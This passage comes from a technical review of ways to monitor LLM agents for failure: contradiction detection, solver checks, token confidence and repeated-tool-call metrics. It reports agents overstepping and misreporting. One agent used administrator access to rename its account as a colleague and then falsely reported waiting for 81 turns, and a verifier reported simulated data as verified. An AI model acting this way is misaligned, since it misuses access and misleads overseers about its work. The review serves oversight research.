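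The four kinds also require different information to detect. A monitor can find conflicting statements by reading only what the agent writes. It also needs the arguments of the tool calls to discover that the agent opened the wrong file. The other two checks need the tools' results and the user's messages.

### Finding contradictions in text

An entailment model takes two statements and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. To check a run, a monitor can split the text into statements and test them in pairs. Each test takes little compute, but 200 statements make 19,900 pairs. The model also receives each pair without its context, which can matter: "The total is $41,200" and "The total is $47,900" conflict only if both refer to the same month.

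A judge model is an LLM that reads all or part of the trajectory with instructions to look for problems. It can use the context, but it costs more to run, and its verdict depends on how it interprets the instructions.

The two methods can disagree about most of the contradictions that either one finds. *Privacy Washing* (2026) applied both to companies' privacy policies, looking for commitments that conflict with stated practices. In a pilot, a panel of three judge models confirmed 126 contradictory pairs. The entailment model had scored 112 of them (89%) below its threshold for a contradiction, many at exactly zero. The panel dismissed 57 of the 71 pairs that the entailment model had flagged, including some that a reviewer had classified as genuine contradictions. Neither method is reliable enough to be the standard for judging the other.

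Much of a judge's advantage comes from seeing the full dialogue. *VISTA* (2025) used 250 dialogues in which a model contradicted itself and 250 in which it did not. It measured accuracy by F1, a score from 0 to 100 that is high only when precision and recall are both high. GPT-5 scored about 25 when it checked individual claims without the full dialogue, 86 when it checked them with the dialogue, and 89 when it judged the dialogue as a whole. The small model Llama-3.1-8B scored 67 as a judge, the same score it would have received for calling every dialogue contradictory.

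Contradictions are harder to detect in longer texts. *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-4o on documents that were either consistent or contained one self-contradictory sentence. The model caught 79% of the contradictory documents but also flagged 30% of the consistent ones. If one agent run in five contained a contradiction, only about 40% of the alarms from a detector with these rates would be correct. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) used a judge to look for contradictions in stories of 10,000 to 100,000 words, and reports that the number of errors a judge finds levels off as the amount of text grows. A judge may therefore miss a larger share of the contradictions in a long transcript.

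GPT-4o is an old model, and a judge that sees more of an agent's work can do far better. *trajectory-judge* (2026) planted faults in agent trajectories, including 200 that left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that read each step flagged all 200 and none of 100 clean runs. The same model, judging only the outcome, flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on their type, but these flags were guesses because it received exactly the same input for a faulty run as for its clean original. The step judge's perfect score comes from planted faults, however, and natural errors may be harder to spot.

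The choice of judge also matters a lot. Tang and colleagues gave 21 models pairs of conversations, with a single flaw planted in one conversation in each pair. The models had to identify the worse conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. On the Elo scale used to rate chess players, Gemini 3.1 Pro finished nearly 1,200 points above gpt-oss-20b. Weak judges tended to call every flaw "evasion". Since every pair contained a flaw, the test does not measure how often a judge would flag a sound conversation.

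### Checking an answer with a solver

Some constraints can be written as formulas, and then a program can check them exactly. A solver searches for values that satisfy a set of formulas or proves that no such values exist. A monitor can keep a record $L$ of the user's constraints and, after each answer $A$, ask the solver two questions:

$$\text{Is } L \text{ satisfiable?} \qquad \text{Is } L \cup \Phi(A) \text{ satisfiable?}$$

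Here $\Phi(A)$ is the answer written as formulas. The first question tests whether the record is consistent, and the second tests whether the answer agrees with it.

Suppose a user asks an agent to schedule three meetings, Design, Testing and Planning, on Monday, Tuesday or Wednesday. Meetings may share a day. Over three messages, the user says that Design must come before Testing, that Planning and Testing must be on different days, and that Testing must be on Tuesday. With the days numbered 1 to 3, the record is

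$$L = \{\, d < t,\;\; p \neq t,\;\; t = 2 \,\}.$$

Since $t = 2$, the first constraint forces $d = 1$, and $p$ can be 1 or 3, so the record is satisfiable. The agent's answer now puts Design on Monday and both other meetings on Tuesday. When the monitor adds $d = 1$, $t = 2$ and $p = 2$ to the record, the solver finds that the answer violates the constraint $p \neq t$.

Now suppose that the monitor misreads the third message and records $t = 1$. Design would have to happen before Monday, so the record itself is contradictory and no answer can satisfy it. The solver can also find the smallest set of conflicting constraints, which is $d < t$ and $t = 1$. Removing either one makes the rest satisfiable. The Planning constraint is not in this set, so whoever repairs the record can ignore it.

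Kawada (2026), in *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning*, used this method on 816 problems in scheduling, seating plans and logic puzzles. Each problem had four to ten turns, and each turn added one to three constraints. Four open models had to give a complete solution at every turn. In the most successful setup, the system told a model when a check had failed and gave it up to two more attempts. Kawada then sorted the wrong answers that remained:

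| Model | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Record itself contradictory | Answer violated a consistent record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 30% | 3,970 | 0 | 3,970 |
| Qwen3-32B | 38% | 3,504 | 66 | 3,438 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 69% | 1,775 | 1 | 1,774 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63% | 2,117 | 2 | 2,115 |

The record was contradictory in 0–1.9% of the failures, depending on the model. In the rest, the record was consistent but the answer violated it. Kawada calls this "satisfiable drift" (unrelated to an agent drifting over weeks) and concludes that models rarely contradict themselves but forget what they have agreed to.

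The design of the problems explains much of this result. Kawada kept only sets of constraints that could all be satisfied together, so a record could contradict itself only if the system had recorded a constraint wrongly. Repair removed few contradictions because there were few to remove. Across all attempts, the checks found a contradictory record 219 times and a conflict between answer and record more than 34,000 times. Those conflicts are also self-contradictions in the ordinary sense, as when an agent accepts that Planning cannot be on Tuesday and then puts it there.

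Comparing each answer with the record exposed nearly all of the remaining wrong answers in the experiment, whereas a monitor that tested only the record would have missed more than 99% of them. This comparison becomes more valuable as a conversation grows, since even with repair, gpt-oss-120b's accuracy fell from 93% at the first turn to 40% at the tenth.

Short tests can miss a large share of contradictions in open-ended tasks too. *When Stories Evolve* (2026) had agents continue stories for 20 steps. In a group of Qwen models, 37% of the contradictions appeared after step 10, and in a group of leading models, 56% did. A solver can't check whether a story is coherent or a reply is "friendly but brief". Kawada expects agents to break earlier commitments in open conversation as well, but tested only problems with formal constraints.

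### Do agents notice contrary evidence?

An agent may hold a belief despite already having information that contradicts it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply, although two of the results it had received showed that something was wrong.

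To find out how common this is, Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. Most tasks involved answering questions using web searches and files. Claude read each trajectory in full, identified the earliest fault that contributed to the final failure, and recorded what happened to it. Of these faults, 42% were wrong decisions made with adequate information, 26% were fabrications, and 11% were tool results that the agent misread or dropped. Claude also found a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its actions in 43 runs.

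Faults tended to occur early. In the 88 runs from Who&When, a public collection of human-labeled failures, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. The median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. Two-thirds of these runs came from a system whose median run had nine steps, so for many of them the 18% mark is about the second step.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence against the error before the failure became visible. In 32 of those 68, the evidence was there when the fault entered. The agents rarely used it:

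- In 41 runs, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it.
- In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the result as verified.
- In 7 runs, an agent acted on it, but the run failed anyway.

In 60 of the 68 runs, no agent acted on the evidence. An agent, a tool or a verifier flagged some deviation in 29 of the 95 runs, though not always because of this evidence. There was some response in 34 runs, but none fully removed the faulty state and only four removed part of it. Typically, the agents made a new plan but kept the belief that had caused the problem. Wang and colleagues judge that returning to the state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the agent would have repeated it.

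These results show that evidence is often available, but not how well an alarm based on it would work. The study includes only failed runs, so it cannot give a false-alarm rate. Successful runs probably also contain search results that conflict with the agent's belief, and sometimes the agent is right to ignore them. An alarm triggered by every conflict might go off in most successful runs too.

The choice of runs also makes agents look worse at repair than they are. The sample excluded runs in which an agent noticed a fault, corrected it and succeeded. Within a failed run, the annotator recorded only a fault whose consequences lasted to the end, so a fully repaired fault could not count. The finding that no response removed the faulty state is therefore close to true by definition. Agents did repair some errors in these runs. In 11 runs, the annotator placed the fault later than the step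 that human labellers had marked as decisive, and in most of these the agent had repaired the earlier mistake before a different one caused the failure.

A model made all the annotations, and Wang and colleagues have not measured its agreement with human annotators on the full set of questions. Its choice of faulty step was within one step of the human label in 52 of 88 runs. The model was also told that every run had failed, which makes contrary evidence easier to recognise than it would be for a monitor watching live. In one system, 16 of the 29 runs did not fail purely because of reasoning, since they ended when a content filter stopped the coordinating agent and the surrounding software supplied an answer that no agent had written.

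### Failures that contain no contradiction

In the other 28% of Wang and colleagues' runs, the annotator found no contrary evidence. This proportion can be much higher when a model works without tools. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) studied Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. In one problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The model wrote that 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. Every equation is true, but nothing in the problem calls for multiplying the eggs by three, and the correct answer is $18.

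Only 32.9% of the model's failures contained a false equation that a program could locate. In the rest, the arithmetic was consistent and the mistake was elsewhere, often in the choice of what to calculate. Hegde built a detector that checks whether a solution's equations are true, whether it uses the numbers in the question, whether it calculates what the question asks for, and whether each step uses only numbers already given or derived. The detector also uses patterns in the wording. Its overall AUROC on the test questions was 0.741, but it did poorly on solutions that followed a wrong plan correctly, flagging 12% of them, compared with 18.3% of correct solutions. With 180 wrong-plan solutions and 268 correct ones, that gap could be due to chance, but the detector plainly didn't help find wrong plans.

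Llama-2-7B solved only 28% of the problems at its first attempt and is very weak by current standards, so the 32.9% may not apply to other models. They still share the limitation, because a wrong plan carried out correctly leaves no false equation to find. Stronger models make fewer arithmetic mistakes, so an even larger share of their mistakes could be in the plan.

Hegde exposed many of these mistakes by changing a number in the question. A program repeated the model's original steps with the new number, and the model solved the changed question from scratch. When the price of an egg was changed from $2 to $5, the original steps gave $205, while the model answered $450. The two answers conflicted for 81% of the solutions that followed a wrong plan or misread the question. They also conflicted for 46% of correct solutions, because the model often got the changed question wrong. The test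 compares two solutions instead of looking for contradictions within one, so a model that makes the same mistake both times will pass.

### When a contradiction is a good sign

Suppose the agent in the hosting example had read the finance department's message and written, "I opened the 2025 file by mistake. The correct figure is $47,900." The run would contain two incompatible totals but reach the correct answer, and a program that only collects statements would still flag it. Hegde acknowledges this problem in the equation checker, which would count "12 × 4 = 46... no, 48" as a false equation. A monitor therefore has to check whether the agent withdrew one of the conflicting claims and whether its later steps use the corrected one.

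A contradiction check also has to separate what an agent asserts from what it reports. Rodrigues (2026), in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, studied teams of three agents planning a trip, where one agent's instructions contained the wrong destination. A judge compared each agent's output with six facts. When the agents could read one another's messages, the share of facts that the judge marked as contradicted rose from 29% to 55%. Rodrigues first thought the error was spreading. Three other judge models then relabelled the outputs, counting only claims that an agent made as its own, and the increase disappeared. Of 50 outputs from the teammates, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another agent or source and one gave the correct destination. The original judge had penalised agents for pointing out a contradiction. However, the new labels also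 come from models, and human checks are still pending.

Research is mixed on whether backtracking, where a model reconsiders or abandons an earlier step, is a good sign. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) examined models that reason through internal numerical states instead of written text. On 32% of questions, the model favoured one answer for at least three steps and then switched to another. Its accuracy was 34% higher on these questions than on the rest. The abandoned answer was usually the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, which suggests that the model was correcting a superficial first choice.

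*The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) found that the timing of written backtracking distinguishes wrong solutions from correct ones better than its presence does. The study examined 6,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B to 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the 2024 problems, 93–96% of correct solutions and nearly all wrong ones contained backtracking, using a moderate threshold for what counted. It began earlier in correct solutions, after about 2,000 words compared with 3,000 in wrong ones. But in the last 5% of a solution, backtracking appeared in 4–5% of segments in correct solutions and 21–25% in wrong ones. Wrong solutions also had more than twice as many clusters of repeated reversals. Comparing solutions at the same relative position controls for their length but not for the difficulty of the problem.

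In *AbductionBench*, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) measured unresolved contradictions separately from backtracking. They tested eight models on tasks that require finding the best explanation for some evidence, such as a diagnosis. From the first steps, unresolved contradictions were more common in wrong solutions than in correct ones, which made them the earliest sign of an error among the measures tested. Backtracking near the middle was also more common in wrong solutions, so it usually did not lead to a successful correction in these tasks. The judge for both measures was gpt-oss-120b, which was near the bottom of Tang and colleagues' ranking, and Salimi and colleagues did not systematically test its accuracy.

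Their results also show that consistency can be weak evidence that an answer is correct. In 400 episodes, models had to name the group behind a cyberattack and received new evidence over four to six turns. They gave the same name at every turn in 78.5% of the episodes, yet only about 20% of all final answers were correct. The models changed a wrong first answer to a correct final one in seven episodes, and a correct first answer to a wrong final one in two.

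## What do clusters of low confidence reveal?

A language model calculates a probability for every token it might write next, so we can measure its confidence during a single run, even if the run contains no contradiction. In the hosting example, the agent's confidence might have dropped as it chose between the two spreadsheets. But confidence also drops at harmless choices, such as how to begin a sentence, and models make some mistakes with high confidence.

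### Where confidence comes from

The simplest measure is the probability of the token that the model picks. Another is the entropy of the possible next tokens,

$$H_i = -\sum_j P_i(j)\ln P_i(j),$$

where $P_i(j)$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$. This is the formula for semantic entropy, applied to tokens instead of groups of answers. If the agent is split 55 to 45 between "2026" and "2025", the entropy is 0.69 nats. If it is split 99 to 1, the entropy is 0.06.

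Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, use a third measure, which they call token confidence. It averages over the $k$ most likely tokens:

$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln P_i(j).$$

Low probabilities raise the token confidence score, so the score is high when a model is nearly certain. Its first choice then takes almost all of the probability and leaves very little for the others, whose logarithms are large and negative. With $k = 3$, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.005 give a confidence of 3.31, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 give 1.24. Entropy and token confidence both describe the choice the model faced, regardless of which token it picked.

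Verbal confidence is the probability a model states when asked how likely it is to be right. Bouchard and Chauhan showed each model the transcript of its own run and asked whether the task had succeeded and how likely that verdict was to be right. They also tried a variant, P(True), in which the model answers "True" or "False" and the score is the probability it gives to "True".

Companies that sell access to closed models usually withhold token probabilities or supply only the top few. Bouchard and Chauhan obtained the five most likely tokens at each position from GPT-4o mini, but the other studies in this section used only open models. Without token probabilities, an operator can't compute entropy, token confidence or P(True), but can still use verbal confidence, which needs only text.

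### Why clusters matter

The average confidence over a whole response does not show whether low-confidence tokens are scattered or clustered, but averages over shorter windows can. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens, 50 with a confidence of 5 and the rest with a confidence of 20. The overall average is 19.25 wherever the 50 tokens are. If they are evenly spread, every window of 100 consecutive tokens contains five of them, so the lowest window average is also 19.25. If they are adjacent, the lowest window contains all 50 and averages 12.5.

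Fu and colleagues call the average over a window group confidence. For a window $G_i$ containing the tokens up to position $i$, it is

$$C_{G_i} = \frac{1}{|G_i|}\sum_{t \in G_i} C_t .$$

The window slides along the text, and they summarise a whole solution in one of three ways:

- Lowest group confidence is the score of the least confident window.
- Bottom-10% group confidence is the average over the 10% of windows with the lowest scores.
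- Tail confidence is the average over the end of the solution, usually the last 2,048 tokens.

The length of the window determines what it can detect. Fu and colleagues mostly used windows of 2,048 tokens. In a window that size, a cluster of 50 tokens at confidence 5 would lower the average confidence only from 20 to 19.6. Their measures therefore respond to long passages of low confidence but hardly at all to one difficult choice, such as an agent's tool call, which may be only 30 tokens long.

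### Choosing between solutions by confidence

Fu and colleagues used these scores to improve majority voting, in which a model solves a problem many times and the most common answer is chosen. They tested five open models on four sets of competition mathematics problems and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. For each problem, they generated 512 solutions, kept the most confident 10%, and weighted the remaining votes by confidence.

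In the best-known result, gpt-oss-120b reached 99.9% accuracy on one of these competitions, AIME 2025, using tail confidence. A plain majority vote scored 97.0% and a single solution 91.8%. The competition has 30 problems, so the gain over plain voting is less than one problem.

A second version of the method saves computation by abandoning weak solutions early:

1. The model writes 16 complete solutions to the problem.
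2. The system sets a threshold that only the most confident 10% of these solutions pass, judged by their lowest window.
3. The model writes further solutions, and the system stops each one as soon as a window falls below the threshold.
4. Sampling ends when one answer holds 95% of the weighted vote, or after 512 solutions.

This version used 44–85% fewer tokens than a plain vote over 512 solutions, depending on the model and the competition. The largest saving, 84.7%, was again for gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, where accuracy was 97.9%. The 99.9% accuracy came from a different version of the method.

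Agreement between solutions accounts for much of the token savings. When Qwen3-32B solved the AIME 2024 problems, stopping low-confidence solutions cut token use by 30%. Also ending the sampling once the answers agreed raised the savings to 67%.

Fu and colleagues also compared the measures. The table gives average accuracy over 23 combinations of model and benchmark. Every row except the first is based on only the most confident 10% of solutions.

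| Part of the solution used to measure confidence | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (plain majority vote) | 83.0% |
| First 10% of tokens | 81.9% |
| All tokens | 83.9% |
| Least confident 10% of windows | 84.0% |
| Least confident window | 84.4% |
| Last 2,048 tokens | 84.5% |

The least confident window beats the average over all tokens by only half a point, and that difference comes from one combination of model and competition. On that competition, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.3% with the overall average and 92.0% with the least confident window, while a plain vote scored 92.9%. Without this combination, both measures average 84.1%. Confidence helped on these problems, but there is little evidence that clusters of low confidence were more informative than a low average.

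Filtering can also make results worse. In 8 of 20 combinations on the mathematics problems, ranking solutions by their least confident window and keeping only the top 10% did worse than a plain vote, by up to 4.7 points. Fu and colleagues attribute these losses to the model sometimes being most confident in a wrong answer. Keeping 90% of the solutions was safer but improved results very little.

Choosing between solutions is also easier than raising an alarm. A filter only has to rank attempts at the same problem, and Fu and colleagues used 16 complete solutions to each problem to set its threshold. A monitor watching a single run has no other attempts to compare it with, so it needs a threshold that works across tasks.

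### The end of the reasoning is the most informative

Filtering solutions by confidence over the first 10% of tokens did worse than not filtering. Fu and colleagues suggest this is because a solution's opening mostly restates the problem and explores plans, so it is of little help in predicting whether the answer will be right.

In *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Liu, Liu and Ran (2026) took 1,200 questions from each of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (harder mathematics) and MMLU (here, multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics). A small model with 1.5 billion parameters answered each question 128 times. The researchers then trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, to recognise correct solutions from the sequence of confidence values, without seeing the question or the text of the solution.

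When NeuralConf received only 64 consecutive confidence values, it generally did better the closer those values were to the end of a solution. The last part of a solution was also more informative than a first part of the same length. The model has usually settled on an answer by the end, so its confidence there probably reflects how well the answer fits the preceding work. Confidence near the end is useful for checking a finished answer, but it leaves little time to intervene.

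NeuralConf also separated right solutions from wrong ones better than tail confidence did, so averaging confidence over the last tokens misses some of the information in the sequence. On ReClor, a harder test of logical reading, confidence was barely informative for the 1.5-billion-parameter model but much more informative for a 7-billion-parameter model.

Liu and colleagues also tried the filters from *Deep Think with Confidence* and got worse results than Fu and colleagues had. Keeping the 10% of solutions with the highest tail confidence gave 92.3% on GSM8K, 93.7% on MATH and 74.7% on MMLU, compared with 93.3%, 94.7% and 81.7% for a plain majority vote. Liu and colleagues point out that 10% of 128 solutions leaves only about 13 votes, compared with 51 in the original study. The smaller number of votes may explain the worse results, but they do not report a vote among 13 randomly chosen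 solutions, which would separate its effect from that of the filter. Weighting all 128 votes by NeuralConf's scores did slightly better than a plain vote on all three benchmarks, but the gain was at most about two of the 300 test questions in each.

### Cliff tokens

A model's confidence is its own estimate. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, measured how its actual chance of success changes from one token to the next. They took a solution, cut it off after a given token, had the model finish it 64 times, and counted how many of the endings were correct. They repeated this at every token. A cliff token is one at which the estimated chance of success falls by more than

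$$0.1 + 1.645 \times \text{SE},$$

where SE is the standard error of the difference between the two estimates. In practice, the chance has to fall by at least 18 to 24 percentage points.

In one example, Llama-3.1-8B was factorising 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. It wrote a 7 instead of the 3, and most continuations from that point gave a wrong answer.

Cliff tokens are different from low-confidence tokens. Finding them requires repeated continuations and the correct answer. Neither is available while an agent works, so cliff tokens can be used to study failures but not to signal them as they happen. Finding them also takes a lot of computation. Analysing 1,610 solutions by seven models, none with more than 8 billion parameters, took 4,047 hours on high-end graphics processors.

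Ko and colleagues found 709 cliff tokens in 358 of the solutions, and 32.4% of these solutions still reached the right answer. In one solution, Qwen3-4B's chance of success fell from 69% to 34% and later from 44% to 16%. The model then wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic, which raised its chance to 80%. Neither drop occurred at the wrong number itself.

To test whether cliffs cause failures, the researchers generated new continuations of failed solutions from just before and just after the first cliff. For Llama-3.1-8B on school-level problems, 60% of continuations from before the cliff succeeded, compared with 23% from after it. The difference was much smaller for some other models. For Qwen3-4B on the same kind of problem, the figures were 38% and 36%, though these came from only four solutions.

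Some of the cliffs are probably statistical noise. Ko and colleagues report that between 9% and 48% of cliffs, depending on the model, occurred where the model gave its chosen token a probability above 99%. They treat these as a distinct type of failure, but a real cliff can't occur there. Let $p$ be the probability of the chosen token, $S$ the chance of success after it, and $Q$ the average chance of success if the model picks something else. The chance of success before the choice is $pS + (1-p)Q$, so the drop is

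$$pS + (1-p)Q - S = (1-p)(Q - S) \le 1 - p .$$

If $p$ is above 0.99, the chance can fall by at most one percentage point, far short of the 18 required. Noise can easily produce larger apparent drops when researchers test every token. With 64 continuations per token and a true chance that stayed at 50%, noise would produce a false cliff about once in every few hundred tokens. A solution with a false cliff has nothing to recover from, so models probably recover from real cliffs less often than the reported 32.4%.

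The same formula implies that the chance of success can fall by 18 points at one token only if the model gave the alternatives a combined probability of at least 18%. Every real cliff therefore occurs at a point of some uncertainty, but few uncertain tokens are cliffs. In Qwen3-8B's 230 solutions, 31% of all tokens fell below about 99% certainty, yet there were only 96 cliffs, including false ones. An alarm at every uncertain token would nearly always be wrong. A mistake that the model was bound to make causes no cliff, because the model's chance of success was already low.

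Random sampling occasionally picks a token that was not the model's first choice, and these tokens were a more specific warning sign. They made up about 5% of all tokens in Llama-3.1-8B's solutions but 53% of its cliffs. Entropy and token confidence can't identify them because neither depends on which token was picked.

### Do token probabilities work for agents?

An agent's run consists of many pieces of text, with tool results in between. To turn token probabilities into one score for the run, a monitor needs rules for which tokens to count and how to combine the turns.

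In their tests of tool-using agents, Bouchard and Chauhan used only the tokens of each action, meaning a tool call or a message to the user, and left out the reasoning before it. They had the agents write tool calls as ordinary text so that the token probabilities would be visible for every model. They scored each action by the product of its token probabilities, by their geometric mean, and by the entropy over the five most likely tokens. They then used the score of the first action, the last action, or the least confident action, or the average over all actions.

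Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, this gave 240 results. In 91 of them, the AUROC was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. If the scores had contained no information, about 120 results would have been below 0.5, so the scores contained some. But in 21 cases the whole 95% interval was below 0.5, and chance alone would produce about six, so higher confidence did go with failure in some settings.

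Changing how scores were combined across turns could reverse the result. For Qwen3.5-9B on telecommunications tasks, the product of the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.725 when averaged over all actions and 0.228 when taken from the first action only. Using the least confident action, the nearest equivalent of lowest group confidence, was no more dependable. Scoring that action by the geometric mean gave GPT-4o mini an AUROC of 0.72 on retail tasks and 0.24 on telecommunications tasks, although the second figure comes from only 12 successful runs. Across all the customer-service tasks, the best fixed choice of score and method had an average AUROC of 0.53. An operator would have to test each score on their own agent and tasks before relying on it.

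One likely reason is that wording affects token probabilities more than substance does. Suppose the hosting agent's call to open a spreadsheet has 30 tokens. The agent gives the year a probability of 0.55 and each of the other tokens, which are mostly fixed syntax, 0.99. The call's score, the geometric mean, is 0.97. The agent then writes the manager a message in which each token has a probability of 0.8, because there are many ways to phrase it, so the message scores 0.80. A monitor looking for the least confident action would flag the harmless message and miss the uncertain choice of file. Semantic entropy avoids this problem for final answers by grouping those with the same meaning, but these token scores have no such step.

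Asking the model about its run worked better on average than using token probabilities. The better of verbal confidence and P(True) in each of the 20 combinations had an average AUROC of 0.69. The equivalent figures are 0.63 for token probabilities and 0.71 for agreement between actions. Self-assessment takes only one extra call, but its quality also varied. P(True) scored between 0.75 and 0.85 on the BFCL tool-calling tasks and between 0.23 and 0.66 on airline tasks. Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3 both succeeded on 74% of the airline tasks, yet P(True) scored 0.36 for one and 0.66 for the other.

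Calibration was just as uneven. The average gap between a model's confidence in its runs and its actual success rate was as low as 5 percentage points for GPT-4o mini's verbal confidence on telecommunications tasks, and as high as 56 points among the self-assessments.

### What happens after a tool result?

Tool results can make an agent more confident without making it more accurate. In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three open models in three harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that carries out its tool calls and returns the results. They measured token entropy for two of the models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, on mathematics, science and general expert questions.

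Entropy often fell after a tool returned a result, whether or not the run ended correctly. Some long runs with wrong answers also had low average entropy. This is probably because a tool result makes the next words easy to predict. When the hosting agent adds up the 2025 spreadsheet and gets $41,200, it can copy that number into its answer with near certainty. Its token probabilities reflect how well the answer follows from the text so far, which already contains the mistake.

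The low-entropy failures that Zhou and colleagues single out come from the OpenCode harness and from models working without tools, so the pattern may depend partly on the surrounding software. The harness does affect accuracy. Qwen3.5-27B answered 80% of the GPQA-Diamond questions correctly on its own, but only 66–78% in the three harnesses. A confidence threshold chosen in one harness may therefore need rechecking in another, even with the same model.

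### When doubt is a good sign

Low confidence can also mean that an agent has noticed a difficult choice. Suppose that in one run of the hosting task, the agent lists the folder, finds two similar file names, and checks the dates before opening the right one. This run contains a cluster of low confidence, but its answer is right. In another run, the agent confidently gives a wrong answer because it opens the first file it finds without noticing the second.

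In *THINKROUTER*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) recorded the probability of the most likely token at each step while Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b answered science questions and wrote short programs. In most comparisons, the reasoning behind wrong answers contained fewer low-confidence steps than the reasoning behind right ones. The models were using Soft Thinking, an unusual technique in which the next input is a blend of several likely tokens instead of a single one. Xu and colleagues suspect that blending incompatible options can itself make a model overconfident, so the result may not carry over to ordinary written reasoning.

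Fu and colleagues list "wait" among the low-confidence words that disrupt a solution and lead to later errors, but in Ko and colleagues' example, the same word began the correction that fixed the answer. Whether the doubt gets resolved probably matters more than whether it occurs. This would help explain why confidence near the end is so informative, and fits the earlier finding that backtracking late in a solution is a worse sign than backtracking early.

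The difference between the two studies may also come from what they compared. Fu and colleagues ranked solutions to the same problem, where an unusually hesitant attempt stands out. Xu and colleagues pooled answers to different questions, some of which call for more hesitation than others. A monitor that watches an agent do one task after another has the same difficulty, unless it has a baseline for how much hesitation is normal in each kind of task.

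## Do erratic or repeated tool calls show that an agent is losing its way?

Confidence scores require a model's token probabilities or an extra question to the model. Tool calls are easier to observe because the software that runs them can log each tool's name, arguments and result. In the hosting example, the log would show three mail searches with nearly the same wording.

### Counting the patterns in a log

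Failed calls are the simplest to count. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Early Diagnosis of Wasted Computation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Failure-Aware Observability*, divide the number of tool results that report an error by the number of all tool results,

$$\text{ToolErr} = \frac{N_{\text{err}}}{N_{\text{tool}}},$$

and raise a separate warning for a streak of failures. The hosting run would score 0, since every call worked.

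*DeLoop* (2026) counts a tool call as a repeat if the agent has already made the same call with the same arguments and received the same result. In one run, an agent counting clusters of servers searched three times for an unvisited server without marking the one it had found as visited, so every search returned the same coordinates. The second and third searches were repeats. A call that returns something new doesn't count, so an agent can reread a file after editing it without being flagged. But the rule would flag an agent that sensibly checks whether a long job has finished and keeps getting "not yet".

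Agents often change a word or two between calls. *AgentEHR* (2026), a study of agents that work with patients' records, compares the arguments of successive calls as text. The similarity score is twice the number of matching characters divided by the total number of characters in both texts. The study flags ten calls in a row to one tool with a similarity above 0.95, or more than 15 similar calls over a whole run. Searches for "cloud hosting invoice March 2026" and "cloud hosting invoices March 2026" score 64/65, or 0.98. Changing only the year in the invoice search, from 2025 to 2026, scores 62/64, or 0.97, so correcting the hosting agent's mistake would also look like a repeat.

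An agent can also repeat a cycle of several actions. *TIDE* (2026) treats a run as a path through a series of states and counts a loop only when the agent repeats a cycle immediately after completing it. The first time through counts as exploration, and the loop ratio is the share of all actions that belong to the repeats. If an agent goes from state A to B to C and back to A, does the same again, and then takes six new actions, the repeat accounts for 3 of 12 actions, a loop ratio of 25%.

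Tool calls can differ from one another and still add no new information. Li and colleagues count new web addresses and newly extracted facts, and treat several steps in a row with few of either as a sign of stagnation. If the hosting agent's second and third searches only found the finance department's message again, this count would catch it. The rule in *DeLoop* would miss it because the wording changed, and the rule in *AgentEHR* would miss it because there were only three searches.

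The remaining pattern, sudden switching between tools, requires a measure of how varied the recent calls are.

### The Meltdown Onset Point

Khanal and colleagues measure variety by $H(t)$, the entropy of the last five calls at step $t$. The formula is the same as for semantic entropy, but it uses the share of calls that went to each tool instead of the share of answers in each group.

The Meltdown Onset Point is the first step at which the entropy is above a set level and has also risen by more than a set amount since five steps earlier:

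$$H(t) > \theta_H \quad\text{and}\quad H(t) - H(t-5) > \delta .$$

The second condition should separate a sudden loss of order from steady exploration. In the study, however, $\delta$ was 0, so any rise was enough. The level $\theta_H$ was 1.711 bits, or 1.19 nats. Only seven mixtures of tools are possible in five calls:

| Tools used in five calls | Entropy (nats) | Above the level? |
|---|---|---|
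| One tool, five times | 0 | No |
| Two tools, 4 and 1 times | 0.50 | No |
| Two tools, 3 and 2 times | 0.67 | No |
| Three tools, 3, 1 and 1 times | 0.95 | No |
| Three tools, 2, 2 and 1 times | 1.05 | No |
| Four tools, one of them twice | 1.33 | Yes |
| Five tools, once each | 1.61 | Yes |

The alarm therefore goes off only when an agent uses at least four different tools in five calls. An agent could easily do that while working well, for example by searching the web, opening a page, reading a file, writing a report and running a check on it.

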